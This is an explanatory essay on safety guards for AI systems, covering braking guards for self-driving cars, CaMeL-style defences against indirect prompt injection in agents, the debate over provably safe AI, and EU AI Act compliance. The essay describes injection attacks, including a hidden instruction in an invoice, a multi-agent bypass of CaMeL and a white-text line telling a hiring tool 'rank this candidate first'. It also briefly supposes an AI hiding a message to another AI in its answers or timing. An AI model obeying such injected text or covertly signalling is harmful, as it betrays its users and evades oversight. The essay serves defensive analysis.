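Here v is the speed, t is the time before the following car starts to brake, b₁ is the braking the following car can rely on, and b₂ is the hardest the car in front can brake. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, b₁ = 6 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the following car travels 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking. The car in front travels 56 metres, so the safe gap is about 34 metres.

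The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If worn tyres on a wet road reduce b₁ to 4 m/s², the safe gap rises to 71 metres. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* uses a more cautious version of the formula, in which the following car may accelerate until it starts to brake. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², the safe gap rises from the original 34 metres to 42.

An engineer can check this guard without analysing the learned controller. The controller could have a billion parameters or be retrained every week, and the guard would still brake when the gap became too small. But the guard can't prevent every crash. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the gap is already too small, and the guard can only brake, which may not be enough.

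In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe an established version of this approach in nuclear power stations. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If it lets conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back within a safe range while the plant keeps running. If that fails too, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to the highest standard. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

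Automatic emergency braking similarly guards against human drivers' mistakes in ordinary cars, but its protection can be narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions. Those systems met the earlier voluntary standard, not Standard No. 127. A self-driving car would need protection against many more kinds of accident, since one classification of crashes by human drivers has 37 categories.

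### When the guard relies on learned perception

The following-distance guard needs a measurement of the gap. If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the car can crash even if the guard's arithmetic is perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI to perceive the surroundings or choose an action. An unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can meet this condition, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can find its position and turn it back. A self-driving car on a city street usually can't, because only learned perception can describe the other road users in detail.

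Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again. It never worked out her path. A guard that relied on that software for the paths of other road users could not have checked the car's course against hers.

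Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look for designs that need less trust in learned perception. They compare eight, of which these are the most instructive:

| Guard | Source of information | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Check on actions | The same learned perception as the main controller | None |
| Check on actions | Two different learned perception systems, combined | Weak |
| Simple backup | Conventional sensors and software | Strong, but its interventions may be crude |
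| Simple backup plus a check on actions | Conventional for the backup, two learned systems for the check | Strong, with fewer crude interventions |

Two different perception systems are probably better than one, but it is hard to show how much better. Multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible test that could establish this with high confidence. The size of the benefit matters much less in their preferred design, where the conventional backup has to provide the safety and the learned check only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

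That backup is hard to build for a car. A radar with conventional software can detect that something is ahead, but the car may brake just as hard for a steel plate or an empty cardboard box as for a person. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions they call a "micro-ODD" (operational design domain). In slow traffic, the car might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow down early. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right backup, and a mistake there would disable the protection. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, but they don't demonstrate it.

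Changing what a system has to do can be easier than improving its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automated shuttle bus, which would no longer need sophisticated perception if it ran on a separate track.

The control research published since then has mostly not addressed this problem. Lv and colleagues take the location of each new obstacle as an input from a perception system. They do not address errors in that input, beyond suggesting that the unsafe set be enlarged if a bound on the error is available. Shen and Chou likewise assume that the true state lies within a stated distance of the estimate. These methods work for measurement errors. If a sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the guard can add 2 metres to the safe gap. But if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there is no estimated position to add a margin to.

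### Enforcing rules outside a language model

The task is easier for a guard on the office agent, because a payment request contains an exact account number and amount, which conventional software can read without interpreting a picture. The company can also limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read the supplier database but not change it.

Permissions don't prevent misuse of the actions they allow. If an agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, a fraudster could send it an invoice containing a hidden instruction to email him the records. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in material the agent will read. Checking each step separately would not stop the attack, because the agent has permission for both.

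CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by separating the agent's plan from the material it reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request, but none of the outside material, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A "quarantined" language model reads the outside material and extracts values from it, such as an amount or an email address. It has no access to tools.
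3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies and allows or blocks the action.

The hidden text in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email or add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside material can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't create a new branch. The guarantee holds however easily an attacker can fool the quarantined model, so it doesn't depend on measuring that model's robustness.

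An attacker can still change the values that the plan uses. If the plan is to pay the amount on the invoice, a false amount leads to a false payment even though the plan hasn't changed. Policies are meant to prevent this, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example that forbids any money transfer whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Under that policy, an agent that copied these details from invoices couldn't make any payments. To make payments, the company would have to take the account from its approved list and the amount from its own purchase order, and use the invoice only to decide which order to pay.

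### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Published accounts differ widely on how much this protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, and that the agent completes about as many tasks as it does without CaMeL. In the test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against the released CaMeL software, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper introduces, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

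The policies probably account for part of the disagreement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes tests of CaMeL with and without them. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but it completed far fewer tasks. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Even the guarantee about the plan failed in two trials without policies. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file contained. A high completion rate and a strong guarantee may therefore come from different configurations, so a buyer needs the completion rate and the attack results for the same configuration.

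Some attacks remain outside CaMeL's guarantee by design. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that in one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document's instructions. The other was an error in the benchmark's scoring. Several independent systems have trouble with the same cases, which suggests that rules about the source of information can't solve them. A rule against obeying documents blocks the task when the user wants the agent to obey one, but without the rule a forged document works. The office agent's job consists almost entirely of such tasks, and CaMeL cannot tell a forged invoice from a real one.

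Planning in advance is also harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't look at the screen, so its plan has to cover the windows and error messages that might appear. Plans in the main version averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

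### Several agents, and rules about a whole task

Companies increasingly use agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. An agent may take a value from outside material and include it in an instruction to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads text that the first agent had kept from its own privileged model. The researchers carried out this attack on three agents that each met the single-agent guarantee.

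Their remedy is to send trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The 0.2 percent comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it may understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was smaller for more capable models.

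CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as a security team's requirement that an agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before the agent acts. It translates the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could run, and a program called a model checker searches all the paths through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can rewrite the plan. CaMeLoT treats each loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

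This check is feasible because the plan is a short program, which a conventional tool can verify even though nobody can verify the language model that wrote it. The following-distance guard similarly checks a proposed action without analysing the network behind it.

In each of these systems, the guarantee covers the limit that the guard enforces, not how well the system does its job. A car can keep a safe distance by staying parked, and an agent can avoid paying fraudsters by paying nobody. A rule like the one about tickets can require the agent to finish a task, but the model checker can only confirm that the plan includes the step that closes the ticket. Determining whether the agent investigated the incident properly requires the same kinds of measurement as for any other learned model.

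## The case for and against provably safe AI

The guarantees for braking cars and payment agents each cover one narrow limit. Some researchers want to apply the same method to AI systems that could run a power grid or design a drug, and to let those systems act only with a proof that they are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI".

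### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal pairs the AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public decide together what counts as acceptable. The verifier calculates whether the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that other people can check.

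In the formal version, π is the rule by which the AI system chooses actions, m is the world model and ψ is the specification. ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The system qualifies if the verifier shows that this number lies in a permitted range. For any state and action, m can give a set of probability distributions for what happens next. A model of a road could therefore allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction without assigning probabilities to the directions, and the proof would have to hold for every direction.

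Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, gives an example of a specification:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

For automatic braking, this specification limits injuries from needless emergency stops. But if the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, her injury doesn't count, because she would also have been hit had the system done nothing. A system that never braked would therefore satisfy the specification. The maker would need a second specification for the collisions the system is supposed to prevent.

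Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists some of these levels.

| World model (0 to 5) | Specification (0 to 7) | Verifier (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | 1: informal tests |
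| 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 5: no model, because the proof holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

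Proponents of provably safe AI say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. An existing proof that a car stops before an obstacle combines a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification. People disagree about whether anyone can produce such proofs for broader specifications and less controlled surroundings.

As with a runtime guard, nobody would have to analyse the AI system itself. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, describes a "gatekeeper" in a comment on his co-author Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI system can use any method to find a solution, but it has to submit a proof with each one. The gatekeeper, a much simpler program, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof is wrong.

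### The argument for requiring proof

The argument of Dalrymple and colleagues has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems that could do as much damage as a failed aircraft or nuclear plant should meet safety standards at least as strict.
2. Such standards require developers to give quantitative evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety.
3. Tests alone cannot provide this evidence, because they assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests.
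4. A verifier can cover every situation that the world model allows, including ones nobody thought to test.
5. Developers can feasibly build good enough world models, specifications and verifiers, with AI doing much of the work.
6. Developers of such systems should therefore provide guarantees of this kind.

The third premise is well supported for very rare failures, attacks and models that detect tests. Dalrymple and colleagues add that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but it is weaker evidence for requiring proofs, because bridge engineers also rely on inspections and generous safety margins.

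Critics mostly attack the fifth premise. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment even though it may fail, which is a more modest conclusion than the sixth.

### Whether a world model can be good enough

Ammann's essay quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers had a guarantee that its landing software contained no bugs of certain kinds, but no proof that it would land safely on Mars. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, proving that a system is safe within a world model only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the model matches reality.

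Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. For a proof to be sound, the model must include everything that might happen, but it can also include things that can't.

But a model that allows too much makes the proof useless. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds to stop. If the model allows pedestrians to move at up to 3 m/s in any direction, a person could cover 7 metres in that time. A provably safe car might then have to slow down for almost everyone on a city pavement. Its engineers could assume instead that people rarely step into the road without looking, but they would need data on human behaviour to support that. In another comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that models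 can be both sound and tight enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the model's own uncertainty to count in the result. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car's controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in a million. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the formula gives about 96.5 percent, even if the proof is perfect. Reaching a failure probability of one in a billion per hour would require an ε of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the 3/n rule, showing this by observation alone would take about 3 billion hours in which no model error occurs, as long as it would take to test the car without a proof.

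The proof still helps if people have good evidence for the model of the world it relies on. Engineers have measured tyres and brakes for decades, and they can reuse the results for each new car and controller. They have much less evidence about how pedestrians will behave around driverless cars, and that behaviour may change as people get used to the cars.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't establish that people could understand and audit such a model. A safety model also has to include every route to harm, whereas an attacker's model only has to be right about one weak point. They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets outsiders see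 and challenge those assumptions.

Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is solid and small differences don't grow into large ones, as in managing power grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters use well-understood, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the fifth premise. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up to broad protection, especially if they cover critical infrastructure. But someone would still have to show that the most dangerous systems can't get around them.

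The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Ammann wants software that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup controller if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on the model, because it lets an operator find out that the model is no longer accurate. The name "guaranteed safe" does make it easy to forget that the guarantee depends on the model.

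### Three ways to make a DNA synthesiser safe

DNA synthesisers build genetic material to order, and how hard it is to guarantee their safety depends greatly on the specification chosen. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed synthesisers with formal safety guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

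Omohundro replies that the intended proposal is much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is as feasible as an approved list of bank accounts. The proof would not establish whether the board had judged each sequence correctly.

Ammann suggests a specification between these two. Software would block a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This requires far less than simulating the whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would miss a sequence that codes for a poison instead of a virus, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want their specification for synthesisers to cover toxic substances too.

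### Whether anyone can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever something outside the specification, such as human judgement, determines what counts as harm. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If O is whether an outcome is harmful and S is the specification's verdict, the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known is:

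H(O | S) = H(O) − I(O; S)

H(O) is the original uncertainty about harm, and I(O; S) is how much the verdict reduces it. A complete specification would leave no uncertainty, but Young (2025) concludes in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some always remains for an ambiguous concept like harm.

A specification can be incomplete and still prevent harm. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. One specification correctly classifies 90 percent of harmful actions and 90 percent of harmless ones. It provides 0.53 bits of information but permits a tenth of the harmful actions. Another provides only 0.31 bits but forbids every harmful action, along with half of the harmless ones. Safety therefore doesn't require a complete definition, but whoever writes the second specification has to be certain that everything it permits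 is harmless. Young's own remedy, physical limits that hold whatever the software does, is similar in spirit.

A reward function gives each outcome a score, which an AI system tries to maximise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a safe reward function has to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people value. One condition is that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Real values are more regular than this, since someone who minds one broken window will probably mind two. A shorter description might therefore be enough.

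Dalrymple and colleagues also distinguish specifications from goals that a system maximises without limit. A system can fully satisfy a specification such as "keep the reactor below 300 degrees", and it then has no reason to push further. They accept that a rough proxy for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

Another option is to leave harm in ordinary language and act cautiously when its meaning is unclear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that considers several interpretations of a description of harm written by humans. It withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 percent if the system stays silent. If it answers, the probability is 1.2 percent under one interpretation, weighted at 70 percent, and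 10 percent under another, weighted at 30 percent. The combined probability is 3.84 percent, which raises the log-odds by 1.37. At a threshold of 0.5, the system withholds the answer. Under the first interpretation alone, the log-odds would rise by only 0.18, and the system would answer. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity, but it depends on the system estimating harm accurately.

An answer can also meet its specification and still contain something harmful that the specification doesn't rule out, such as a hidden message to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If a million answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about 20 bits. Commenters on her essay pointed out that the time the system takes to answer could also carry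 a message. One asked how much economically valuable work has a single correct answer that anyone can verify. The share is probably small for office work.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. Every program computes a partial computable function, which has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, if some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

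"Never pays an account outside the approved list" is a property of this kind. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for it. They could then use it as follows:

1. Take any program A and any input w.
2. Write a program B that first runs A on w and, if A ever finishes, pays an unapproved account.
3. Ask the checker about B. If A runs forever, B never pays anyone and is safe. If A finishes, B is unsafe.

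The checker's answer would reveal whether program A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. An auditor can still check the short program that enforces the approved list. A general checker can return "unknown", as neural network verifiers do, and the company can refuse to use any program that gets this result. This will reject some safe programs, which is usually acceptable because the company only needs one that passes. The theorem also does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, which always stops after a fixed number of operations. Verifying such a network is possible in principle but may take far too long, because the problem is NP-complete.

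### Whether a general system can stay certified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI system can be both general and permanently certifiable as safe. The paper accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle, and its main argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. It models rewriting as a function Φ that turns each program into its successor. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some technical conditions hold, then Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether rewriting preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can be permanently certified, and calls such systems narrow.

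The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program, because a developer only needs one that works for the system being built. For example, a program might return 0 for every input and rewrite itself each night to return the next number up. It is safe if it never returns a negative number. The program never stops changing, but every version is safe, because adding 1 to a non-negative number never makes it negative. The same rewriting rule can still be dangerous for other programs, for instance if it makes any program whose answers vary with the input return −1 for some inputs. The theorem's conditions then hold, but it is still easy to certify that this particular program will always be safe.

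The argument also depends on how "general" is defined. Gumbau Mezquita requires a general system to be capable of open-ended self-modification, and the only restriction on Φ is that a computer can always calculate it. Yet an office agent could learn thousands of new tasks without ever having permission to change the program that checks its payments. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the result can stop applying if Φ is restricted, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't establish how large that loss is, which is an engineering question.

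The paper also shows that any checker that inspects a finite set of inputs can pass a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This applies to tests, but not to verifiers that calculate from a network's parameters.

The paper does identify a real problem for companies that let AI systems rewrite themselves freely. They have to check each new version before using it, as they would a retrained detector, or restrict what can change.

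### How ARIA's programme changed course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest practical test of these ideas in the sources on both sides. Dalrymple, its first director, planned three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could pass the checks, and applications. He hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use the most capable AI only behind gatekeepers.

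In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to create. Ammann, who has since become director, sets out the new course in the May 2026 plan in *Safeguarded AI*.

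| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A separate strand | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to tools |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Making society more resilient |

Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: AI has advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason implies that the mathematics failed, and physical systems remain a later goal. But the programme has moved towards the problems for which world models are easiest to write. Software is easier to model than road traffic because a program's code largely determines what it does, and there is no comparable text for what happens on a road.

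There is also a precedent in cybersecurity. The US defence research agency DARPA funded formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about software used to require so much expert labour that few companies could afford them, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, and their mistakes waste only computing time because a simple checker rejects every wrong proof.

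Software can check a proof, but no such checker exists for the specification. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a payment program with a proof that it never pays the same invoice twice. If the specification identifies invoices by their numbers, a supplier could send the same bill again under a new number, and the program would pay it. The proof would be correct, so rechecking it would not reveal the mistake. A person who knows how suppliers cheat might notice it by reading the specification.

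AI can also help with this work by suggesting missing rules, or by finding cases in which two versions of a specification give different results and asking people which result they want. Dickson doubts that AI will help as much with models and specifications as with proofs. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up both, but wants people to audit the results because the assistants could introduce errors. In the 2026 plan, she writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a system depends increasingly on its specifications and assumptions.

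Writing a good model still takes a lot of human knowledge. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as part of its work on models and applications. Even if AI could quickly prove every theorem about such a model, someone would still have to ask people in the industry whether the model was right.

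## What regulatory compliance requires

To prove that a system obeys the law, an engineer needs a legal requirement precise enough to check. US Standard No. 127 comes close because it specifies the speeds, light levels and mannequins to use in testing. The EU's AI Act is mostly less precise, since it requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness but leaves others to decide how much is appropriate.

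### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The Act's main technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. They also include AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Software that screens job applications is therefore high-risk, but an agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

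Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to a car's brakes either. EU rules on cars and aircraft are on a separate list. Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account for the rules on that list, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone compliance. Stand-alone systems now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

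### Article 9: managing risk

Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider has to:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Evaluate them for the intended use and for misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
3. Add any risks that come to light after release.
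4. Reduce the risks, as far as technically feasible, until the remainder is acceptable.
5. Test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider fixed in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

The last step is the closest these two articles come to requiring a number, but the provider chooses that number, and many providers may not choose one. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of falling short of the Act, including "threshold underspecification", which means measuring accuracy without stating what result would be unacceptable. By this definition, "better than baseline" is not a threshold. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants is better than one that rejects 25 percent, but 20 percent may still be unacceptable.

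### Article 15, clause by clause

The first clause of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". If a hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90 percent of applications, that level of accuracy may be appropriate when a recruiter rereads every rejection, but far too low when the tool's rejections are final.

The same clause requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but doesn't define how much variation is too much. Small samples make consistency hard to judge. If a tool's true accuracy stays at 93 percent and its provider checks 100 decisions a month, measured accuracy will fall by four percentage points or more from one month to the next about one time in six, by chance.

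Clause 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Lawmakers thus required appropriate accuracy and robustness while recognising that ways to measure them still had to be developed. Providers can't postpone their own duties until those methods exist.

Clause 3 requires the provider to declare, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. An auditor can check that the provider has done this by reading the instructions, but a system with a high accuracy figure can still perform poorly for a small group, such as the few applicants who are qualified.

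Clause 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Nobody could satisfy this literally, because a provider can nearly always add another backup. The clause suggests redundancy and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It also covers systems that keep learning after release. If a hiring tool retrains on the people recruiters chose from its shortlists, the new training data contains no evidence of whether the tool was wrong about the applicants it left off. The developer has to eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it "as far as possible".

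Clause 5 deals with deliberate interference by unauthorised third parties, which the law treats as a cybersecurity issue. It names several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data and designing inputs to cause mistakes. An applicant who hides the sentence "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page is designing such an input.

### Who checks, and what standards add

A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this assessment itself and signs a declaration. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure that already exists for that product. National authorities can investigate afterwards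 and disagree with the assessment.

Articles 9 to 15 form the core of the assessment, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* calls meeting these technical requirements only "a first level of conformity". Full compliance also depends on how the organisation works and on other laws that apply to its sector, such as employment law. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model is responsible for the finished tool, but it may lack the information about the model that it needs to demonstrate compliance, even if the tool meets every requirement.

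Harmonised standards are European technical standards meant to make compliance easier to demonstrate. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, but they then have to justify their own methods.

Almost none of these standards exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies, in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the Act's requirements. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. A provider can therefore earn a presumption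 of conformity for its procedures, but not yet for its system's accuracy or robustness.

AESIA's guide of December 2025 points to a draft called prEN 18229-2, then titled "Accuracy and robustness", for those two properties. That reference is now out of date. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's government, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, keeps the old title above an abstract about transparency. Accuracy and robustness have moved to new projects, Part 4 and Part 5 respectively. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both and lists no draft of either.

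That left 16 months until the requirements for stand-alone systems apply, whereas the quality management standard took more than three years from the original request. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have tried to speed up development by letting AI standards skip the final formal vote if national members approve the draft at an earlier stage. Unresolved comments then wait for the next version, so a standard could come into use with problems that members have already pointed out. Risk management is further along, since CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members as a draft in May.

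In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these bodies work. Openness matters because a committee that put a threshold into a harmonised standard would largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice.

### Why compliance is not a theorem

Lawyers call a term such as "appropriate" open-textured, meaning that its wording doesn't settle every case it covers. Lawmakers often use such terms deliberately. Article 15 has to apply to exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and no single accuracy figure would suit all three.

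Compliance cannot be proved by mathematics alone when a legal requirement uses an open-textured term such as "appropriate". Suppose a provider proves that its hiring tool makes the correct decision on at least 95 percent of a defined set of applications. To show that the tool complies, the provider must also establish that 95 percent on this set is an appropriate level of accuracy. No calculation about the tool can establish this, because it depends on how much a wrongful rejection harms an applicant, what alternatives employers have, and whose interests should count for more.

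Compliance also depends on other companies' products. Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they comply. A tool with 90 percent accuracy might be acceptable in 2028 but unacceptable in 2031 because competing tools had reached 98 percent. A proof about the tool would still be correct, but it would no longer support the conclusion that the tool complies.

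Some duties are exact enough for a program to check. One example, from Driouich and colleagues' classification, is the Act's rule that companies keep a system's logs for at least six months. Anyone can compare the stated period with the minimum. A harmonised standard could make accuracy checkable in a similar way by specifying a test and a pass mark, and a provider could then establish the legal presumption by passing. Levy and Perl's proposed certificate would work similarly, with a public authority choosing the failure limit.

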